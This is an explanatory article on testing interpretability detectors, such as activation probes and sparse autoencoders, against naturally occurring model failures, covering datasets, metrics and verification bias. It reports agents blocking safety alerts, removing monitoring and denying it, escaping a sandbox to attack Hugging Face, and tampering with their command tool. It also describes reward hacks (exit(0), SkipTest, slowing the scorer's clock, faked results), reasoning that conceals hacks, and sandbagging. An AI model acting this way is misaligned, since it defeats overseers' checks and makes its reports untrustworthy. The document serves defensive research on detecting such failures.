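# Validating interpretability detectors against naturally occurring model failures

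## Detectors, natural failures and the scores used to test one

An interpretability detector takes the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text and converts them into a score for some kind of bad behaviour, such as deceiving a user or cheating on a programming task. Developers want such detectors because a model's output can look acceptable even when the model has misbehaved. Researchers have tested most detectors on misbehaviour that they requested from a model or trained into it, because such cases are plentiful and the correct answers are known. Unplanned misbehaviour is rarer and messier, but a deployed detector has to catch it. Testing a detector on unplanned misbehaviour requires ideas from machine learning and from the evaluation of medical tests.

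### Activations and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model represents it as a vector, h, which is a list of usually thousands of numbers. This vector is the token's activation at that layer. The layers also mix in information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the last word of a sentence can carry information about the whole conversation before it.

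A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. They start from texts that already carry a label, 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign request. They run each text through the model and save the activations at one fixed layer, around the middle of the stack. Then they fit the probe, which in its simplest, linear form computes

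score = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h means multiplying each entry of h by its weight and adding up the results, and b is a constant. With a toy activation h = (2, −1, 0.5), weights w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5, the score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6. Training squashes the score into a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts w and b until that number lies as close as possible to the labels. The language model itself does not change. To get a verdict, the developer picks a threshold and flags whatever scores above it. All this is cheap, because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

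The formula gives one score per token, but judging a transcript requires a single score for the whole. The simplest linear probes average the token scores, while others take the highest. This choice of pooling rule matters for long transcripts, where averaging can hide a short bad passage among pages of ordinary text. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts failed on long ones, and they got better results from designs that pick out the highest-scoring tokens. The pooling rule is therefore part of the detector, along with the weights, and a validation has to keep both fixed.

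### Sparse autoencoders and audits

To train a probe, somebody must already have labelled examples of the behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs none. It is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard equations, here with h for the activation:

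f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder, on the first line, turns h into a much longer list f, where σ sets negative values to zero. The decoder, on the second line, computes an approximation of h from f. Each entry of f belongs to one latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction in the dictionary. Training commonly minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total activity in f, which pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) report in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that their team at OpenAI typically uses dictionaries of 2 million latents.

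This training does not give the latents meanings, so they have to be described afterwards. A person, or more often another language model, is given texts on which a latent is highly active and texts on which it is not, and states what the active ones have in common. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a check in which the model that wrote the description predicts which unseen texts will activate the latent and is scored on the share it gets right.

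Even so, a description can mislead. Dupre la Tour and Mossing looked for latents behind a model's habit of validating users' beliefs when it should not. GPT-5 had summarised the top texts for the latent with the strongest effect as long political argumentation. The researchers named the latent "provocative" only after they amplified it and GPT-5 described the resulting output as provocative and incendiary. An auditor searching the list of descriptions for "flattery" would have missed this latent.

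An SAE audit is an inspection of a model that looks for latents linked to bad behaviour. A probe scores a single transcript, while an SAE audit is used to judge whether a whole model has some bad tendency. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that a probe needs a concept specified in advance, whereas an SAE can reveal concepts nobody thought to specify. They use this difference to explain a run of disappointing results for SAEs. In one evaluation they review, covering 113 classification tasks, classifiers built on SAE latents did no better than classifiers built directly on activations. They argue that this is a poor result for SAEs as probes but leaves open how well SAEs work for discovery.

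Results from discovery tasks are mixed too. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator various tools and asked it to name a target model's hidden behaviour in at most ten guesses. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best prompting tool. Access to SAE latents helped little on any type of target. The investigator may be partly to blame, since the study also found that tools which surfaced the right evidence did not always help it.

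Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* shows that a latent can reveal something about a model yet be a weak classifier of single transcripts. In a pre-release audit, Anthropic's researchers suppressed a latent described as "Fake or suspicious content" and saw more misaligned behaviour. They then tested this latent and three related ones as classifiers on 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot. The latents separated misaligned responses from aligned ones only weakly, though better than chance.

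The difference also changes what counts as a case. A thousand transcripts from one misbehaving model provide up to a thousand cases for testing a probe (fewer if many are near-copies), but only one case for testing an SAE audit.

### Natural, elicited and constructed failures

Failures differ in how they came about, and the same behaviour can arise in any of three ways.

An elicited failure is bad behaviour that researchers obtain by instructing or permitting the model to misbehave. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a test prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the President whether a facility is secure after a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, and added stage directions about its posture and steady voice. The statement contradicts the facts in the prompt,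 but the model may have been writing fiction.

A constructed failure is one that researchers deliberately train into a model so they know it is there. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models this way, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. They trained some on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and others on documents that describe it, then trained the models not to confess.

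A natural failure is bad behaviour that nobody deliberately prompted or trained into a model in order to study it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports some from the company's internal use. Monitoring caught the model trying to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases.

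Some failures fall between elicited and natural. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on simulated office and shopping chores, with added pressures such as a corrupted file or a notice from a superior. In one run, the user wanted a return label forwarded to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent created a text file with the original filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The agent was not asked to lie, so the failure was not elicited in the plain sense, but it was not fully natural either, because the researchers had designed the benchmark to put agents under pressure. For cases like this, it is more useful to record who arranged what than to argue over the name.

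Most of the natural cases discussed below involve reward hacking or sycophancy. Reward hacking means satisfying the check that scores a task without doing the task as intended, for example by editing the tests that a program is supposed to pass. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) measures it with two evaluators. A leaky evaluator, which a program can fool, provides the reward during training, and a strict one is used only for auditing. A high pass rate on the leaky evaluator combined with a low one on the strict evaluator suggests hacking. The cases in that study are not natural, because the researchers had told the models about the loophole through prompts or training documents. Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Its best-known natural case is the GPT-4o update that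 OpenAI released in April 2025.

### Sensitivity, false-positive rate and AUROC

Scoring a detector requires a reference label for every case. The label records whether the case is a failure, as judged without the detector. People or another model can supply it. For *hacktrace* (2026), which tests detection of reward hacking in code, GPT-5.4 judged the transcripts and a human annotator audited the labels. Reasonable judges sometimes disagree, but for now we assume the labels are right.

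Each case then falls into one of four cells. Take an invented test on 1,000 transcripts, of which 20 are failures:

| | Reference label: failure | Reference label: benign |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 15 | 49 |
| Detector does not flag it | 5 | 931 |
| Total | 20 | 980 |

Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the detector flags, here 15/20, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags, here 49/980, or 5%. Each figure uses only one column, so neither depends on how common failures are.

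The share of flags that are correct does depend on how common failures are. In the invented test, the detector raises 64 flags and 15 of them are right, a little under a quarter. If the same detector ran on a million completions in which failures were as rare as Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 5, there would be fewer than 100 failures to find and about 50,000 false flags. A false-positive rate that looks small in a paper can therefore make a detector unusable. Kramár and colleagues gave the most weight to false positives on ordinary traffic when they chose their thresholds.

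The table describes the detector at only one threshold. Lowering the threshold can raise sensitivity and the false-positive rate but never lower either. To avoid choosing a threshold, many papers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen benign case, so 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means perfect separation.

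Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a particular threshold. A test set of 10 failures and 100 benign cases contains 1,000 pairs of one failure and one benign case. Suppose detector A scores nine of the failures above every benign case and the tenth below them all, so it orders 900 pairs correctly. Detector B scores ten benign cases above every failure and the other 90 below every failure, so it also orders 900 pairs correctly. Both have an AUROC of 0.9. At a threshold that allows 5% false positives, detector A catches nine of the ten failures and detector B catches none.

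A real probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most deceptive cases at a strict false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to spot false claims in agents' reports and tested it on 37 deceptive and 295 other trajectories (complete runs of a task) from Gemini models. They obtained the activations by replay, which means running the recorded transcripts through a model, in this case the openly available GLM-4.7-Flash. The AUROC was 0.979, but the probe caught only 7 of the 37 deceptive trajectories (18.9%) at a false-positive rate of 1%. It caught 21 (56.8%) at 2% and all 37 at 5%. These false-positive rates are per turn, while the sensitivities are per trajectory. A trajectory has many turns and one false flag is enough to mark it, so the probe could well flag a higher share of honest trajectories than 1, 2 or 5%.

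AUROC can also hide a shift in a detector's scores on new material, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If coding transcripts all scored two points higher than the chat transcripts used to choose the threshold, the shift would not affect the AUROC on coding transcripts, but the threshold might flag nearly all of them. A validation on natural failures should therefore report sensitivity and false-positive rate at a threshold chosen beforehand, with AUROC as a supplement.

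Detectors often have excellent published scores on failures that researchers arranged. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) report probes whose best accuracy in telling deceptive from honest model-written arguments exceeds 90%. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.996 for four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on a standard deception dataset, at every layer past the first 30%. AUROCs were already above 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers, which raises the concern that the probes were detecting differences in the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) rather than deception. A natural failure comes with no instruction to deceive that a probe could detect, and it may also differ from arranged failures in kind or severity. Showing that a detector works on natural failures therefore takes more evidence than a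 high score on arranged ones.

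## Collecting documented failures and correcting for how they were found

Testing a detector on natural failures requires a collection of them. Developers and evaluators have documented such failures in everyday use, in evaluations where nobody asked for misbehaviour, and in training runs. The cases become less natural in that order. Researchers arrange nothing in everyday use, but they write the task in an evaluation. In a training run they also reward the model for passing a check, so a hack is partly a product of their set-up. In every setting, the collection leaves out failures that the search method missed, which can make a detector's measured sensitivity far too high.

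### Failures in everyday use

Most public records of failures in everyday use come from developers. TRT Haber's *OpenAI’ın yapay zekaları kendi güvenlik denetimini devre dışı bıraktı*, a Turkish news report, describes two that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. On 3 October, the company's Sol model was repairing an evaluation system for a user who had told it not to send messages. The model applied this instruction to monitoring notifications too, and blocked an automatic alert to the safety team. On 6 October, the Astra model removed a monitoring system while making some software match a reference version, then told the user it had not. On 17 September, OpenAI had announced six other cases in which its systems hid mistakes, invented missing data or moved files to the internet without permission. Anthropic has also disclosed incidents, including some with Claude Mythos Preview that are discussed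 later in connection with hindsight.

These cases are about as natural as possible, but an outsider can do little with them. A news report or company post describes a case in a paragraph, and a replay needs the full transcript. These accounts also omit how many sessions the six cases came from and how many sessions somebody checked. The developer has the transcripts and the model, so it could run the test itself, but its collection would still contain only the failures that its own monitoring detected. Failures in which the model blocks alerts are probably underrepresented because they are harder to detect.

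### Unprompted failures in evaluations: MALT

Evaluations are a better source of test cases because evaluators keep complete transcripts of many runs. In October 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, introduced MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research problems. It covers 403 tasks and 21 models. METR published only the 7,179 runs on tasks that were already public, which cover 169 tasks and 18 models.

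| Group in MALT | Runs | Did a person review them? |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted runs with a labelled behaviour | 171 (by subtraction) | Yes |
| Runs with prompted or edited misbehaviour | 1,505 | Yes |
| Benign runs | 1,014 | Yes |
| Presumed benign runs | 8,229 | No |

The unprompted runs include 103 that show reward hacking, 32 in which a model gives up with ample resources left, 15 in which it reasons about elements of the task, and 34 with miscellaneous behaviour such as hard-coding solutions. These figures add up to more than 171 because some runs carry several labels. In one hack, the agent had to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Instead of training a model, it put a link to the untrained reference model where the trained one should have been.

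METR found the reward hacks by looking for anomalous scores, by searching for keywords such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and by having a model classify some of the transcripts. A person reviewed each hack before it went into the dataset. All of these methods can miss hacks. A search for anomalous scores will tend to miss a hack that produces a believable score. A keyword search favours runs in which the agent writes about what it is doing, so an activation probe might do well on those runs merely by responding to the vocabulary. A keyword search is also the method least likely to find failures that leave nothing suspicious in the text, which are the ones developers would most like a probe to catch.

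METR also searched for natural examples of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and found none. It therefore wrote system prompts that told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag without getting caught. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had a second model edit out the mentions, for example by changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task".

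The editing matters more for activation detectors than for monitors that read text, because replaying an edited transcript produces activations for sentences the original model never wrote. METR edited the unprompted runs the same way to keep the two groups comparable. It reviewed a hundred runs and found no incorrect edits, so the natural transcripts are probably intact, but it would be safer to ask for the originals before replaying them.

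Pooling the prompted and unprompted runs would also be a mistake, because about nine in ten positive cases would then be prompted. Researchers can't easily add requested hacks to the 103 natural ones either, since METR reports that prompting models to reward hack did not work very well.

METR warns that MALT's natural examples are few and lack diversity, and that the prompted ones are often obvious. It does not consider strong performance on MALT necessary or sufficient for detecting real-world risks. It also warns against treating the label frequencies as base rates, because people did not pick the reviewed runs at random. The 103 hacks make up just under 1% of the dataset, which is therefore not an estimate of how often agents hack. For the same reason, MALT cannot be used to determine what share of a detector's flags would be correct in practice.

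### The break-in at Hugging Face

A much larger failure took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to attack software through one specified vulnerability. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared server for software packages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

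Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for information that would help them fool the automated scorer. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents also ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's products. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production system prompt and tooling could reduce the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by more than 99%. The failure was natural in the sense used here, but it arose under conditions that customers would not normally create.

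The incident came to light without anyone reading what the models wrote, which makes the way it was found useful for a collector. A security tool flagged suspicious network scanning on 27 June. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Another security alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and a day later its staff found evidence linking their own agents to the attack. Network alarms and a victim's logs can expose failures that a monitor of text or activations would miss.

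However, the transcripts came from text searches. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts that contained signs of the intrusion, then 1,196 that mentioned the message board's address (the two sets overlap). Few collections of failures are checked for completeness, but METR checked this one by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and trying to trace each to a transcript. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

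The collection still lacks the benign cases needed to validate a detector. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR's transcripts cover only those that had some contact with the board. About 500 of these did not join the attack, but they make poor controls because most of the board's traffic concerned ways to cheat. A validator would need transcripts from agents that worked on the same tasks and stayed within the rules. The 700 attackers also read each other's messages, so they are far from 700 independent cases.

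The transcripts can also be inaccurate. In at least 96 of them, agents had tampered with the tool that runs their commands, so the transcript shows one command while the computer ran another. METR describes the cases it found as small tests. The tampering did not let agents see outputs missing from the transcript, so a replay should still reproduce what the model processed, but a person labeling the run could be misled about what the model did. METR also had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which made errors that the investigators took some time to notice.

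METR's analysis used the messages and transcripts, not the agents' activations. Its investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI says its own retrospective review covered chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before acting), actions and final outputs in millions of runs.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a later replay of the recorded activity through OpenAI's expanded monitoring system. Activation probes form the system's first layer, and other models then examine the reasoning, the tool use and, where necessary, the whole transcript. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

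This result is for the whole system, so it doesn't give the probes' sensitivity. It also doesn't show that the probes helped, because OpenAI had already estimated in August that its chain-of-thought monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. OpenAI also expanded the monitoring after the incident, knowing what had gone wrong.

### Hacks found during training

Training runs can produce many reward hacks, because a hack that earns reward becomes more common as training continues. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes how OpenAI watched for hacks while training what was then its most advanced model. The model had to write code that passed a set of tests. GPT-4o read each attempt, including the chain of thought, and was instructed to look for signs that the model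 was getting round the tests.

Two hacks spread to nearly every training environment. In one, the model's code called exit(0), which exploited a bug to end the program before all the tests had run. In the other, the code raised a SkipTest exception, which made the testing framework skip the test. The researchers noticed the first hack at about the same time as the monitor flagged it, and the monitor flagged the second before they noticed it. In both cases, the hacking rate fell quickly after they fixed the bug.

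Once the researchers knew what the hacks looked like, they could find them with a simple text search over all of training. They used the results as reference labels. The monitor had caught 95% of these hacks. A second version, which saw the model's actions and outputs but not its chain of thought, caught 60%.

The search covered both flagged and unflagged runs, so the 95% cannot have been inflated by checking only runs that the monitor had flagged. But the figure applies only to two hacks that leave a recognisable string in the code. The monitor also caught hacks specific to a single problem, such as decompiling a leftover file that contained the solution, or writing a fake version of the pandas library to override its checks. The researchers had no string to search for in these cases, so they had no count of the ones the monitor missed. Baker and colleagues accept that there may be many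 hacks they do not know about, although they had come across few that the monitor failed to flag.

They also worry that fixing the bugs a monitor reveals may push the model towards hacks the monitor cannot detect, though they had no evidence of this at the time. When OpenAI later reviewed the training runs behind the Hugging Face incident, it found forms of cheating that had gone unnoticed during training. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it, and was rewarded for doing so.

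### Verification bias and how to correct it

If people check every run a detector flags but few of the runs it passes, they will find most of its correct flags and few of its misses, so its sensitivity will look too high. This problem, called verification bias, is familiar in medicine, where patients who test positive often get a biopsy and patients who test negative usually do not. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 that requires checking only a random sample of the unflagged cases.

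In an invented example, a detector flags 200 of 10,000 runs. Reviewers check all 200 and find 80 real failures. They also check 300 randomly chosen runs from the other 9,800 and find 3 failures.

| | Runs | Runs checked | Failures found | Estimated failures in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 9,800 | 300 | 3 | 98 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 83 | 178 |

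The naive calculation uses only the checked runs, in which reviewers found 83 failures. The detector flagged 80 of them, which gives a sensitivity of 80/83, or 96%.

The correction scales each row up to its full size. Among the unflagged runs, 3 failures in 300 is a rate of 1%, which implies about 98 missed failures across all 9,800. The total is then 80 + 98 = 178, and the corrected sensitivity is 80/178, or 45%.

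The general formula is

sensitivity = (a × p) / (a × p + m × (1 − p))

where p is the share of runs that the detector flags, a is the share of flagged runs that are failures, and m is the share of unflagged runs that are failures. Here p = 0.02, a = 0.4 and m = 0.01, so the sensitivity is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0098), which is again 45%.

The false-positive rate needs the same correction, but here the naive figure makes the detector look worse than it is. Among the checked runs, 120 benign ones were flagged and 297 were not, which suggests a false-positive rate of 120/417, or 29%. Scaling up gives 9,822 benign runs in total, so the corrected rate is 120/9,822, or 1.2%. The detector therefore misses most failures and raises few false alarms, whereas the naive figures suggest that it catches nearly every failure and raises far too many false alarms.

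The correction requires a random sample. If reviewers picked the 300 runs because they looked suspicious, the 1% would probably be too high for the remaining 9,500. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on three failures. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.2% to 2.9%, which puts the sensitivity between about 22% and 80%. When failures are as rare as the ones Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5, a random sample of 300 will almost certainly contain none.

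Reviewers can often learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling some groups of runs more heavily than others, as long as they record each run's chance of being selected. Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged runs score just below the threshold. Reviewers might sample 200 of these and 100 of the other 8,800. Each failure they find in the near-threshold group then counts as 5, and each one in the larger group counts as 88. The sum of these weights estimates the number of failures the detector missed.

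At a 5% false-positive rate, METR's best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacks in the reviewed part of the MALT dataset. But automated classification had helped to find some of those hacks, and hacks that one language model detects are likely to be easier for another to detect. METR also reports that its monitors missed a few obvious hacks that were found by other means. In one run, the agent slowed the scorer's clock to a thousandth of its normal speed, but a monitor based on OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. The true sensitivity is therefore probably below 87%, but there is no way to work out by how much, because MALT's published description does not give each run's chance of being selected. METR also expects about 6% of the presumed benign labels to be wrong, which would be roughly 490 runs.

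An interpretability detector usually faces a different version of this problem, because another method found the cases it is tested on. Suppose there are 100 failures and a text monitor finds 60. A probe flags 54 of those 60 but only 10 of the other 40. Its sensitivity measured on the monitor's cases is 90%, but its true sensitivity is 64%. The measured figure could also be too low, if the probe were better at catching failures that leave no trace in the text. Only a random sample of runs that neither method flagged can show the direction of the bias.

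### What to record about each case

The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to answer questions after an incident such as which models were involved, under what conditions, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether the behaviour goes back to particular training runs. Anyone collecting failures to test a detector needs most of this information and more.

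| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, and whether its weights are still available | Without the weights, a validator can only replay the transcript through a different model |
| The full transcript, including system prompt, reasoning and tool outputs, with a note of any edits or gaps | Activations depend on all the earlier text |
| The task, whether it was solvable, which safeguards were off, and who arranged any pressure on the model | These show how natural the case is |
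| How the case was found: search terms, monitor, threshold and date | This shows which failures are likely to be missing, and whether the detector under test helped to find the case |
| The number of runs searched, the number checked, and each run's chance of being checked | The correction for verification bias needs these figures |
| The incident, task and type of hack | Near-copies should not count as separate cases |
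| Benign runs by the same model on similar tasks | The false-positive rate depends on them |

Some of these entries are hard to recover later. OpenAI stopped running the research model behind the Hugging Face attack within two weeks of the break-in. A collector who finds failures by browsing will not remember how many ordinary runs they saw. The simplest safeguard is to draw a random sample of runs before the search begins and have people review every run in it, however the detector scores them.

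## Deciding which transcripts count as failures

A detector's evaluation scores depend on the reference labels as well as on the detector. A label can record what the model did, whether the action succeeded, or what the model believed and intended. A reviewer can usually see the behaviour in the transcript and can often test the outcome, but can only infer beliefs and intent. Many detectors are nonetheless described as detecting deception, which involves intent.

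### Behaviour, outcome and intent

Suppose a model submits a program containing a call that ends the test run early and reports success. Reading the code shows that the model wrote the call, but not whether the call made the tests pass. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* points out that the call may never run, may not affect the tests, or may be unnecessary because the program is correct. A strict evaluator that the call cannot fool gives further evidence, but a program can also fail it for unrelated reasons. The study therefore counts a submission as a confirmed hack only if it contains one of three known hacking mechanisms, passes the leaky evaluator, which can be fooled, and fails the strict one. In a doubtful case, a validator could also delete the call and rerun the leaky tests to see whether they still pass.

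METR used a different rule for MALT, counting a run as positive if the model attempted the behaviour, whether or not it succeeded. METR concedes that an attempt can be open to interpretation, but for many behaviours it is also unclear what success would mean. The same run can get different labels under the two rules, and *hacktrace*, discussed later, compares attempts with successes directly.

No evaluator can test for intent, so a reviewer has to infer it from the model's reasoning, statements and behaviour in other situations. The reasoning is often unhelpful. In the multi-agent study, Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the reasoning that accompanied each confirmed hack acknowledged it. The reasoning hid the hack or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of cases for two Qwen models, and in nearly 100% for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. "Hid" is itself an interpretation, since a model may leave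 something out of its reasoning without trying to conceal it. One Qwen model could identify the mechanisms as reward hacks when asked, but described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking, so it is hard to say what it believed it was doing.

### Why deception is hard to label

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack the labelled examples needed to test a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome.

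Behaviour can mislead people without being strategic. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators through its shape alone. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play in the garden, because whining has worked before. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. Of the three, only the poker player's deception is strategic. One could test whether a dog is more like the poker player by watching what it does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably just learned a habit.

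The same doubt arises with language models. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a model was trained by reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned to conceal the bias, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues expect that the second explanation is correct, but say it would take further investigation to tell.

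Strategic and reflexive deception may have little in common inside the model, so a detector could catch every strategic case and miss every reflexive one. If the test set labels both as deception, the detector will score poorly even if its developers only wanted it to catch strategic deception.

Roleplay can also make it unclear whether a transcript counts as a failure. The test prompt about the secret service agent comes from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether prompts like this were likely to appear in deployment. All the models except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked to guess the job of the person who wrote a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often chose AI safety researcher. The researchers acknowledge that asking may itself make a model more likely to notice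 that a prompt is artificial, so these results don't prove that the model treats the scenario as fiction while it is answering.

In another test, a model was told that correctly answering a multiple-choice question would help the user build a bioweapon, and was asked to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. Someone labeling the transcript by the letter alone would call this deception, but a model trying to deceive the user would hardly have explained what it was doing.

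A prompt can also change what a model believes. Many tests establish a model's belief in one conversation, then label a contradictory statement in another as a lie. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt saying that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini maintained this identity under most questioning, though strong evidence or near-jailbreak prompts could make it stop. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed the model's belief, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest answer.

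All three difficulties stem from the problem of working out what a language model believes. People can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain. The best evidence of a lie is an action that contradicts it, but a model in an ordinary chat only produces text. Labeling known falsehoods instead of deception does not solve the problem, because a validator still has to show that the model knew the statement was false.

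These objections apply unevenly to natural failures. Roleplay is less of a concern when nobody has written a fictional scenario, but it is still possible. In one MALT run, an agent wrote code that made up search results and commented that a real implementation would search the web. METR read this as a sign that the model knew it was in an evaluation. The doubt about reflexes still fully applies, since training that rewards cheating can make cheating a habit.

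### Labels from the chain of thought and from real use

Smith and colleagues accept that the label is generally unambiguous when a model writes in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive someone, and they consider such labels sound for current models. They call the approach useful but incomplete, because labeling based only on the chain of thought counts every unstated deception as benign. Under such labels, a probe that merely responded to talk of deceiving would get a perfect score, and a probe that also caught unstated deception would appear to raise false alarms.

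They also expect unstated deception to become a bigger problem. Future models may be able to reason more without writing anything down, may write their reasoning in code, or may reason in vectors instead of words. This is already a serious limitation for validating probes, because these labels exclude the unstated cases, where a probe is most needed.

Smith and colleagues also consider studying deception "in the wild", for example in agents that hack their rewards. Agents take actions, which are better evidence of beliefs than chat is. However, they find apparent deception in these settings at least as hard to label as deception in artificial tests, because there are more ways to explain what the model did. They suspect that many cases are reflexive, as when a model has learned during training to modify tests so that they pass. Current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings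 at all.

They still think the work is worthwhile, because if researchers can specify what a detector should catch in current models, they get a useful target that is much harder to fake, though it differs from strategic deception. The same seems true of natural reward hacks. A detector that catches them has passed a real test, but the result is little evidence about whether it would catch a model that was deliberately deceiving its developers.

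### What a behavioural label leaves out

These problems might not matter if the labels record only behaviour. In a footnote, Smith and colleagues raise the possibility of detecting false statements, for instance, regardless of what the model believes. They think this might be a promising practical approach, but note that the result would not strictly be a deception detector.

Behavioural labels work well for some failures. Smith and colleagues exclude sycophancy from their definition of strategic deception partly because behavioural measures can capture it, and a company that can measure it can adjust its training. A behavioural label also suits a developer who wants to stop agents from tampering with tests, whatever the agents' reasons.

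Behavioural labels don't distinguish mistakes from lies. Suppose two agents each report that all tests passed when several had failed. The first misread the output, while the second read it correctly and lied about it. Both get the same label. A probe that detects knowing deception should flag only the second agent, but these labels would give it a sensitivity of 50%. A probe that flags both agents, perhaps because it responds to the words "all tests passed", would get 100%. High sensitivity on such labels therefore supports the claim that a detector finds false reports, but not that it finds lies.

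A behavioural label can also make the detector redundant. If the label means "the agent edited the test file", a script that compares the file before and after the run will find every case. Anyone validating the detector then has to show that it adds something, such as an earlier warning.

Labelling a transcript as reward hacking still requires a judgement about what the person who set the task intended, because reward hacking means passing a check without doing the task as intended. If a test wrongly rejects a correct answer, reviewers can disagree about whether an agent that rewrites the test is cheating or repairing it.

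### How EvilGenie labels reward hacks

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) tried to label reward hacks by behaviour and outcome. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem, a file for its solution, some of the test cases and a script to run them. The researchers did not ask the agents to hack, but they made it easy, since an agent could read the expected answers or edit the script.

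They used three automated checks. First, they withheld 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and flagged any solution that passed the visible tests but failed a withheld one. Second, they flagged any edit to the test files. Third, they had language models read the problem and the final code and classify the solution as a reward hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. A heuristic here is a shortcut that works for many inputs without solving the general problem, such as returning 0 for every large input. For the three commercial agents, a person reviewed a case if any of five model judges or either of the other checks flagged it as a possible hack.

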